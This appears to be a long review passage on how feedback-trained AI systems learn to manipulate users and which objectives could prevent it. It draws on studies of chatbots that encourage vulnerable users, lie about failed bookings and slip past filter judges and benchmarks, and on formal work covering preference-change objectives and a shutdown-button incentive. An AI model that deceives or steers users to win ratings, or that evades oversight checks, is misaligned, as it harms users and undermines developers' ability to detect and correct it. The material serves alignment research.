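In therapy-talk and political-questions, the standard conversation consists of one message, one reply and one rating, so the simulation contains no later preferences for the reply to affect. Deleting every effect on later preferences would not change the training, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition the chatbot does not exploit user tampering. A real gambler who received this encouragement might well want to gamble more afterwards, but that change would come after the rating and would be a side effect.

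The advice task is different because the user's choice feeds back into the score. Another language model estimates how likely the user is to take the action, and the simulation draws the outcome from that estimate and adds it to the conversation. To isolate the incentive, a tester could retrain the chatbot with the probability of the action fixed, regardless of what the chatbot advises. The equivalent step in the booking task would be to show the user the error message. The published study compares the chatbot's behaviour before and after training, which shows what it learned but not how much each of these paths contributed.

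Only the political news simulation contains a change in preferences that persists into later rounds, and there a "preference" is just a probability of clicking. An objective meant to protect users by giving a system no reward for changing their preferences could therefore stop the recommender's second phase, but it would still fully reward a chatbot for telling a smoker what he wants to hear.

### Why safety data and judges fell short

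Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing safety data into every round of training. The data came from two public collections in which people had compared harmful and harmless replies. Even when this data made up 75 per cent of the training examples, the chatbot's behaviour in therapy-talk improved very little.

They also had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In separate versions, they gave it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the conversations it rejected as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but no version was best across all the tasks.

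In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter did not change the ratings, so users still rated the chatbot lower for telling them about errors. Lying and changing the subject both avoided mentioning errors. The filter's judge caught most of the lies, so the remaining examples taught the chatbot to change the subject. The judge had access to the failed booking, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception, but it let much of this behavior through. It also had trouble detecting subtle nudging in the advice task.

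The filter fell short for a different reason in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge recognised harmful replies quite well, and the conversations it approved were much milder than the chatbot's average output. But the chatbot still learned to produce clearly harmful replies from these borderline examples. A developer who inspects only the filtered training data would underestimate how badly the trained model behaves.

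### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

One of the sycophancy tests in the study asks quiz questions and adds a hint, such as the user's belief in a wrong answer, to see whether the model's accuracy changes. Another asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, and checks whether the feedback becomes kinder when the user claims to have written the piece. In a toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Training on gameable feedback often had no effect on these scores. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

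These tests include no users who want permission to start smoking again and no notes that mark a user as gameable, so a model that misbehaves only under those conditions will pass. However, the learned behaviour did spread beyond the training task, as a model trained on the advice task also lied about bookings. Adding safety data made the benchmarks more misleading, because it improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer.

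Williams and colleagues learned more by giving the trained model the same user twice and changing only the character traits in the notes. A developer can run this test with any clue the system can see, but must first think of the clue, and few would think of favourite colours. Judge models also detected overt harm in replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, but outside evaluators usually don't have those prompts.

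Reading the model's reasoning was less useful. When asked to write down its reasons before answering, the therapy chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the booking task, writing out its reasoning stopped the chatbot from inventing bookings, but the chatbot still did not mention the error.

### Other models and other audiences

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran the closest follow-up, reported in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the tasks, leaving out bookings, and trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. A separate judge scored how harmful each reply was, and the researchers measured the difference in scores between replies to gameable users and replies to everyone else.

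In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap. In the advice task and political-questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). These figures come from eleven models and use the largest gap at any point in training, which can make an erratic run look worse than a steady one. Still, the reversal is large enough to rule out any simple claim that bigger models are safer or more dangerous in this respect.

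Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the cause by making the advice task more like therapy-talk, one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the one in therapy-talk only after they also stated the users' vulnerabilities explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to an explicit warning but are better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This fits the earlier result that a chatbot learned to target users by favourite colour faster than by a description of them as gullible.

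Safety training seems to account for the protection in therapy-talk. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training exploited users roughly as much as the smallest chat models did. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, whereas Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 different conversations, which makes a rare harmful reply more likely to be selected. A model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of what it would learn. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no gap at first but ended up with a larger one than the two smaller models in its family.

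Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to exploit users. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark in the advice task, where models that were less sycophantic before training exploited users less. The same benchmark did not predict exploitation in therapy-talk, so a good score is reassuring only if the deployment resembles the advice task, which a developer may not know in advance. These results are consistent with the earlier finding about sycophancy tests, because that finding concerned models that had already learned the behaviour.

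Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn high ratings with harmful replies but did not need them to do so. Asking the user a question raised the rating in both advice settings, and many of the larger models earned high ratings in therapy-talk with little harm. A model rewarded for encouraging a bad habit can therefore also have a harmless way to earn nearly the same score. Which behavior it learns depends partly on what it already tends to write.

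Another simulation used an audience instead of an individual user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played twenty people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. Averaged over two training methods, false or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while the other's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

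The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales and a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but according to the detailed results these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches. A persuasive false claim about a product works by changing the customer's beliefs, and the study does not show that it changes what customers want. The study suggests that the model's persuasive skill carries over to people, who preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

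Neither follow-up settles what happens with much stronger models or much longer conversations. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their reversal extends to the most capable systems. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten conversational steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and reasonably expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, though their experiment provides no support for that expectation.

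### What simulated users can establish

The follow-up by Eshuijs and colleagues depends on two language models, one that judges harm and one that plays the user. The three researchers rated 150 replies, and the harm judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. They could compare the simulated user only with a second language model, and the two agreed poorly. The evidence that the replies were harmful is therefore much stronger than the evidence that real users would have rewarded them.

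Simulated users are easier to please than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants on 165 tasks for AI agents. The simulators were excessively cooperative, showed no realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. A customer who gets annoyed and demands a confirmation number would be much less likely to reward a false booking report with a good rating. But if a simulated user likes almost everything, the difference in ratings between honest and dishonest replies may be too small to learn from. A test with simulated users could therefore overstate or understate how readily a system learns to be dishonest.

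Test results also depend on which language model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A tester who wants to know whether a system will exploit a small minority needs accurate simulations of minorities in particular.

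*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed some behaviours of real users and produced others that real users don't show. In a test of influence, a system cannot learn to exploit a human weakness that the simulator lacks, so it will wrongly appear safe. The system may also learn to exploit a weakness that only the simulator has, using a trick that would fail outside the simulation.

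Longer conversations could make these problems worse. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models and grew more so as the conversation went on. In simulated conversations, but not in human ones, more sycophancy from the user went with less from the model. Testers would most like to simulate slow influence over many messages, but this may be where simulated conversations differ most from real ones.

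The advice task relies on a language model to predict whether a person will act on what the chatbot says. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested a related ability by asking models to predict how far real people's beliefs had shifted after conversations with a manipulative chatbot. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts were about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions accounted for about 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. The models also systematically misjudged the size of the shifts, and that size determines whether influencing a person benefits the system.

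Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give gameable feedback, and they point to a study by Wen and colleagues that found milder effects with human evaluators. The 2 per cent result supports this reply, as long as such users exist and their messages or records distinguish them from other users. If those conditions hold, a simulation can show that an ordinary training method will lead a system to exploit a weakness in the feedback without anyone intending it. The simulation doesn't measure how common that weakness is among real users, and a system that shows no problem in simulation may still be unsafe, because the simulated users may lack the weakness.

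A designer can still use a simulation to decide what to measure in people. The designer can vary the strength of the assumed effect, retrain the system each time, and find how strong the effect must be before the system starts to use it. For the strong left reader, the calculation above gives a factor of about 1.026. The designer would then measure whether one opposing article raises such a reader's clicks on articles from their own side by more than about 2.6 per cent, and whether the increase lasts for the next 29 recommendations.

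## Deciding which influence is objectionable and whose judgment counts

Suppose a designer finds that one opposing article raises a reader's later clicks by 5 per cent. The recommender can therefore gain by changing its readers, but the figure does not show whether anyone should object. A cookery site whose recipes make people keener on cooking would produce a similar figure. The designer still has to decide which parts of a person need protection, and from what kind of influence.

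### What makes a state delicate

Delicate states, such as political beliefs, combine two properties that Farquhar and colleagues name separately. They are *subtle*, or hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, or easy to harm by deliberate action. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle. Besides the lack of a defensible ranking and distrust of the designers who would have to describe one, these are:

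- The designers may be able to write the reward but not enforce it. If the state is the device that computes the reward, a system that alters the device can also remove the penalty for altering it.
- The law may forbid the reward. A trading system that influences a market price on purpose may be committing market manipulation.
- The designers may leave the state out because of how they have divided up the work, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

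The enforcement problem also arises when people rate the system's answers. A user who has come to enjoy flattery no longer rates flattering answers poorly, so the change in the user removes the penalty that would have discouraged the system from causing it. If a public broadcaster wants its recommender to have no aims about how viewers vote, the reason could be a division of work.

Some parts of a person's state are manipulable without being subtle. An agent can easily corrupt a customer's belief about a booking, but it is also easy to specify that the customer should believe the booking exists if and only if it does. If somebody can check the booking, the designer can reward accuracy and doesn't have to treat the belief as delicate.

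If a state is classed as delicate, the designer should not reward a system for steering it. But this classification doesn't identify which changes would wrong the person, and some changes are ones people ask for.

### Influence that people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A maths tutor has failed if its pupils' beliefs don't change, and someone who seeks therapy for a fear of flying wants to feel differently. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that many institutions shape preferences openly, for instance through moral education or public-health work on smoking.

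In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, short AI-generated dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months (cited in Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*).

A rule against changing people at all would forbid these dialogues, and it is also hard to follow in practice. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, propose rewarding a recommender for keeping preferences stationary. They represent a user's tastes at time t as a vector pₜ, and the reward is the inner product of pₜ with the starting tastes p₀. This equals 1 when the two match and falls as they separate. In their model, if the recommender always picks the available item closest to p₀, the user's tastes converge on that item. A finite catalogue may contain nothing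 that matches the user exactly, so this policy can itself change the user's tastes. Choosing items at random in suitable proportions does much better. But the reward also penalizes changes that are good for the user, such as discovering opera.

### Five tests for objectionable influence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The causal diagram already covers incentives, and an incentive alone doesn't make influence objectionable, because a tutor scored on exam results has an incentive to change what pupils believe. The other three axes are candidate tests of whether influence is objectionable. Work on preference and value change adds two more, whether the person wanted to change in this way and whether the process was legitimate.

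*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. The false booking report fits this definition, because the customer does not know that the agent is managing their belief to get a good rating. A guilt trip does not fit it, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives guilt trips as a classic counterexample. If a companion chatbot tells a user who is logging off that it will be lonely all evening, the user can see what it is doing and may stay anyway. Franklin and colleagues conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can mislead if we rely on it alone.

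*Intent.* Under one definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Intent matters legally because the European Union's AI Act targets "purposefully" manipulative techniques, as distinct from accidental effects. But a maths tutor that works out which counterexample will correct a pupil's misconception is also planning to change a belief, and few people would object. The test is also hard to apply to systems that influence people without a clear plan. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the designer's intention, or at whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. Flattery, for example, is now a foreseeable result of training a chatbot on thumbs-up data.

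*Harm.* The same article considers a platform that keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. The harm in one evening may be no more than undone laundry, but over time a person can lose years. A designer who tests each recommendation separately would see no harm in any of them. A test based only on harm would also pass a health app that invents frightening statistics to make people walk more. The users would be fitter, but many would object if they found out.

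*The person's own wishes.* A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to want less sugar. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that users desire some changes in their preferences, whether or not the recommender caused them, and that a system that respects users' autonomy must take these meta-preferences into account. But meta-preferences may change too. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a woman asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. This change goes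 against her original meta-preference, but she may no longer have it, so whether the change is objectionable by her own standards depends on when we ask her.

How much a person's approval counts also depends on what they have had to choose from. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when it has adjusted to what a person can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Someone who has seen only short clips for a year may sincerely want nothing longer, but their approval is weak evidence in favour of the recommender that chose the clips. Adaptation doesn't always corrupt a preference, though. An injured runner who comes to love swimming has adapted too, and Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009.

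The fifth test is legitimacy, which depends on how a person came to change rather than what they came to value. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on which value changes are legitimate, a term that political philosophers use for the procedures of institutions. Suppose two people join the same church. One has argued with its members for months and can leave at any time, while the other joined after the members had cut her off from all her friends. We can object to the second process without ranking religions, so a designer who can't rank a person's beliefs can still use this test.

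The test is harder to apply to a recommender that shows a reader only accurate articles, but in an order that hardens the reader's views. The reader can check every article and stop at any time, but can't see what the recommender left out. People may well disagree about this recommender even if they agree about the church.

None of these tests works alone. Covertness and intent are mainly evidence about how the person was influenced, and the harm test requires someone to decide what counts as a loss. I think the test of the person's own wishes comes closest to what we care about, but it requires choosing between their wishes before the change and their wishes after it.

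### A reward function that changes with the person

Carroll and colleagues provide a formal language for that choice. A standard *Markov decision process*, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and one fixed reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* lets the reward function change:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world and A is the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a possible state of the person, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their evaluations. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change either. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that a person in state θ would assign to a step.

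A person in one state can also evaluate what happens while they are in another. Someone sober can have firm views about what a bartender should do later that night, and may have different views by then.

In this model, a person's reward function is the best estimate that available methods could produce of how they would currently rate each possible step, so it can include biases and passing moods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could ever recover a single "true" reward function, because designers would have to correct every bias in the person's feedback or put the person in an ideal state of knowledge and calm.

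A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all H steps. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every state θ that the person could reach. The designer must then choose a utility function over whole histories, and so decide whose ratings count. The designer must still make this choice if θ is treated as part of the ordinary state of the world, because each step needs a single score and different versions of the person may score it differently.

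### Two cases with the same numbers

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a viewer conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts the viewer in an influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of the viewer rate the actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural viewer | 10 | −100 |
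| Influenced viewer | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, the natural viewer gives constant inaction 30 points and constant exposure −300, while the influenced viewer gives constant inaction −300 and constant exposure 300. No policy is best for both viewers, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose that the viewer starts in his natural state and that the reward for each step is his rating of it at the time. Exposure scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for inaction. Over H steps, exposure scores 100H − 200 and inaction scores 10H, so exposure scores higher whenever there are at least three steps. The system therefore turns the viewer into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes, because his later high ratings outweigh his initial low one.

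Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, though others would find that paternalistic.

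Any objective that depends only on the ratings and transitions must treat Diana and the viewer alike, so it cannot get both cases right if exposing the viewer is wrong and nudging Diana is right. This argument depends on the model leaving out details such as that the conspiracy theories are false or that Diana signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

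Carroll and colleagues argue that lowering the natural viewer's rating below −100 would not settle the conflict. His dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist might justify a rating low enough to outweigh all the later enthusiasm, but the influenced viewer could then raise his own ratings in response, and so on without end. Adding the ratings together also assumes that both versions of the viewer use the same scale, and nobody knows how to check that.

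### The reluctant poet

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each further step of it at −10.

Derek wants a certain kind of life, and living it would change his preferences. A system scored by his original preferences should therefore encourage him to live it. This is a problem for the view that a system has no reason to change a person's preferences if the score uses only the original ones.

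### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count. The table shows the best policy under each objective for the viewer and for Derek. The viewer starts in his natural state with at least three steps left, and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Who rates each step | The viewer | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Expose | Leave alone |
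| Final | The person at the end | Expose | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural-shifts | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, with no influence on their state allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with no planning beyond it | Leave alone | Encourage |
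| Privileged | One version chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version, with inaction as the standard | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Recommenders that maximise total clicks resemble the **real-time** objective, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. This objective rewards any change in the person that raises later ratings by more than it lowers earlier ones, and it doesn't help Derek with what he most wants. It can even give a higher score to a policy that every version of the person considers worse. Suppose a calm user rates option A at 2 and option B at 1, while an excited user rates them at 20 and 10. Option B leaves the user excited and option A leaves them calm. Both versions prefer A, but for a user who starts calm, choosing B three times earns 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 points and choosing A three times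 earns 6.

Under the **final** objective, the system gains by exposing the viewer even if there is only one step, because he has already changed when he rates the exposure and gives it 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then gain by flattering them or hiding information. The objective also gives no credit for keeping a promise to an earlier version of the person. The assistant in the healthy-eating example would get no credit for refusing to order fast food if its user will have stopped caring about healthy eating by the end.

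An objective can judge every outcome by the user's **initial** reward function. A developer who learns a user's reward function once and then optimises it is doing something similar. If the viewer had started out influenced, the best policy would be to keep him influenced and to draw him back if he ever recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A therapy chatbot with this objective would encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that its user initially endorsed, even if the user would later have questioned them. The objective also rules out dialogues like those in Costello and colleagues' experiment, which talked committed believers out of conspiracy theories.

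A **natural-shifts** objective scores each outcome by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system, which avoids some lock-in. Carroll and colleagues place Farquhar and colleagues' proposal in this group. The objective still rewards encouraging Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone. It can also reward clickbait that destroys a reader's trust in a site, because a reader who never saw the clickbait would still trust the site and rate the next headline highly. Under this objective, a teacher gets no credit for helping a pupil to value something the pupil would never have discovered alone.

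The **constrained real-time** objective permits only policies under which the person's state is as likely to follow any given course as it would be if the system did nothing. It therefore doesn't reward influence, but it forbids lessons and therapy along with manipulation. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

A **myopic** system, which looks only one step ahead, has no reason to change the viewer for the sake of later reward, but it will still use clickbait or encourage Derek because those bring immediate reward. If the viewer is already influenced, it will keep him that way. It also can't plan a course of lessons whose benefits come later.

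Under the **privileged** objective, the designer chooses one reward function and applies it throughout. One proposal is to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person in that condition and ask. Choosing the natural viewer's reward function protects him, but if the designer chooses the ambitious Derek's, the result is an unhappy poet. The objective rules out anything the chosen version of a person does not value, however much the actual person wants it.

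**Unambiguously desirable.** The last objective gives every version of the person a veto. Writing EU_θ(π) for the expected total that version θ gives to policy π, it requires

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, it selects a *Pareto efficient* one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The tired Diana vetoes the trainer's nudges, so this objective forbids a service that the energised Diana would want. Versions that would exist only if the system manipulated the person also have a veto, because Θ includes every state that some policy could bring about.

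Even this objective can reward questionable influence. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, so that he drinks two. The anxious man rates his new situation at −5, but every version of him prefers it to inaction, so the system does this under the unambiguously desirable policy. The comparison doesn't include whether frightening him was a fair way to get him to drink more.

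Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the veto, so following the criterion would often mean doing nothing. They are right that the criterion is cautious, but it also requires Pareto efficiency, which rules out inaction whenever another policy is better for some version and worse for none, as in the water example.

### How far the pessimistic conclusion reaches

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples show that each objective fails in some situation, so none suits every purpose. But the examples don't show that all eight would fail in a particular product. The designer of a narrow system can list the ways it might influence people and choose an objective that handles those cases acceptably.

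Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts also depend on moral intuitions. Someone who thinks Derek should get his life's wish, whatever the consequences for him, will judge the initial objective more favorably than they do.

The eight objectives are not the only possible ones. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to use a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. A simple version gives weight w to the natural viewer and 1 − w to the influenced one. Over three steps, exposure scores 300 − 600w and inaction scores 330w − 300, so the system leaves the viewer alone only if w is above about 0.65. A weight that high would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because the numbers in her case are the same.

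Gathering more information about the person looks more promising than adding a ninth formula. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A friend deciding whether to nudge Diana would consider what she asked for last week. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate changes in the person's state, which would express meta-preferences directly. The natural viewer could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist while the tired Diana welcomed becoming energised, even if both rated the individual actions identically. The designer would still have to decide what to do if the influenced viewer approved of his transformation.

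### Limits on how far and how fast people change

Kanwal and Tran propose to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being subject to several constraints, one of which limits influence directly. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy that gives the assumed course of the person's preferences. The gap at time t is the distance d between the expected preferences under the two policies:

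Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The constraint caps the sum of these gaps at a budget B and each individual gap at δ_max. With a budget of zero, expected preferences must follow the baseline exactly, which is close to the constrained real-time objective. A larger budget allows for teaching. The baseline can also depend on the system's purpose. For example, Kanwal and Tran would compare an educational system with a human tutor.

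The second cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. Suppose preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline stays at 0.5 and δ_max is 0.1. The system may move a pupil's preference from 0.5 to 0.6 in a single step but may never move it to 0.7, even over ten years. To limit speed, the designer would have to cap how much that distance changes from one step to the next.

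The budget also has the odd effect of restricting lasting changes more than brief ones, because a change uses some of the budget at every step it lasts. A remembered lesson that moves the pupil to 0.6 for fifty steps uses 50 × 0.1 = 5, while a fad that moves the pupil equally far for five steps uses 0.5, a tenth as much.

Comparing averages can also hide influence. If a system pushes a user to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, the expected value stays at 0.5 and the measured gap is zero. The constrained real-time objective would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of whole courses of development.

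A limit on the size of the change treats the viewer and Diana the same if they change by the same amount. Kanwal and Tran's other constraints help to separate such cases. Under *epistemic integrity*, the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not increase. This would stop a system from spreading false conspiracy theories but would allow an honest nudge to exercise. *Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person regrets the outcome at the end. It has the same weakness as the final objective, because a system can satisfy it by making the person content. Another constraint limits conflict between short-term wants and deeper values, and a further one favours keeping the person's options open when their wishes are uncertain.

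Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch. They report no experiments and leave open the distance measure, the baseline and the size of every limit. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or violence. Designers can use the proposal to state how much influence they consider acceptable, but not to determine how much that should be.

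*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the similar phrase "bounded personalization" for a different idea. It proposes that a model adapt to individual users within safety limits that apply to everyone. This limits how far the model adapts to the user, but not how far the user may change.

An assistant can also influence people by keeping them as they are. Tomašev and colleagues model a user's values V and an assistant's picture of them, M, which follows the user with a delay:

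M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The assistant pulls the user towards this picture by α(M − V) at each step. If M is 0, V has just moved to 1 and α is 0.2, the assistant pulls V back by 0.2 in the next step, unless other influences offset it. Analysis and simulations of the model suggest that a fixed α can stop people from adapting when the world around them changes. The model assumes the pull towards past values, so these results are not evidence that real assistants have this effect.

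The model does show why the baseline for a limit on influence matters. This assistant would satisfy a limit on distance from the user's starting point, because it keeps the user close to that point. If the baseline is instead how the user would have developed without the assistant, holding the user back also counts as influence.

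## Writing an objective that ignores effects through the person

To give a system no reason to steer some part of a person, a designer has to write an objective that gives no credit for doing so. This means changing which consequences of an action count, because leaving the person's state out of the reward is not enough. Jessica Taylor (2016) formalised a way to do this in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credited the idea to Chris Olah. Her first example is an AI that maximises a reward signal but should have no reason to rewrite the program that computes it.

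### Taylor's two copies of the action

Let A be the action, B the channel to ignore, and C the outcome, which is worth U(C). Taylor draws the action twice. The first draw, from a distribution d, determines B, and the second draw, from d′, determines everything else:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d when both are scored with the channel that d produces. This means the agent can't gain by changing its action while B stays as the agent's usual behaviour would leave it.

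In the three-round reader example, B is the reader's mood in the later rounds, and the recommender chooses only the first article. If the recommender usually provokes, the mood is agitated, and a matching article would earn 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1 clicks against 1.7 for a provoking one, so provoking is not optimal. If it usually matches, the reader stays settled, and matching earns 1.5 clicks against 1.1 for provoking. Matching is therefore the only optimal choice.

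In some problems no single action is optimal. Taylor describes an agent that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button, with these scores:

| Action | Button pressed as a result? | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

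An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Under Taylor's rule, if an agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and the agent would do better to make ten paperclips. If it always makes ten paperclips, it causes the button to be pressed, and would then do better to shut down. The only optimal distribution gives these two actions equal probability. Each then has a calculated score of 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

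The agent no longer has a reason to tamper with the button, but its actual score is always 0. The calculated score of 5 comes from combinations of action and button state that never occur.

The mixture arises because the agent's own behaviour supplies B. A reply to Taylor, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, instead takes B from a distribution over actions that the designer fixes in advance. Its formula conditions on B rather than setting it, and a commenter pointed out that an agent could exploit this by entering a lottery and arranging for the button to be pressed if it loses. The agent has then won whenever the button stays unpressed, so the lottery looks like a certain gain. Intervening on the button removes this loophole because the intervention doesn't change the odds of winning. An objective that considered only cases where a customer stayed calm would have the same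 flaw, since an assistant could gain by annoying the customer whenever one of its gambles failed.

A comment on Taylor's post describes a different problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the button will be pressed, and the agent sees the coin before choosing what to make. Taylor's formula draws a new value of B, and the coin gives no information about that value, so the agent makes the same product after heads as after tails. A recommender with this objective would ignore signs that a reader was going to be upset anyway.

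### Effects along permitted paths

Pearl had already defined effects that travel along chosen paths. His *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin that may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that plans to remove the headache wants to know whether the drug would still be effective. To find out, it needs to switch off the path from the drug to the headache and leave the other causes of headaches alone. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would not work, because patients take different amounts, and setting every headache to zero would also remove the headaches that people get for other reasons.

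Let x be treatment, x* no treatment, Z the amount of aspirin and Y recovery. Pearl defines the *natural direct effect* of treatment as

E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)].

Z(x*) is the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without treatment. For the reader, x is the provoking article, x* is the matching article, and Z is the mood in the later rounds. The first term is the 1.1 clicks found earlier for a provoking article that leaves the reader settled, and the second is 1.5. The direct effect of provoking is therefore −0.4, so an objective that counts only this effect rejects the provoking article. The effect through the mood is 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6. The two effects add up to the total gain of 0.2 in this example, though they need not in general.

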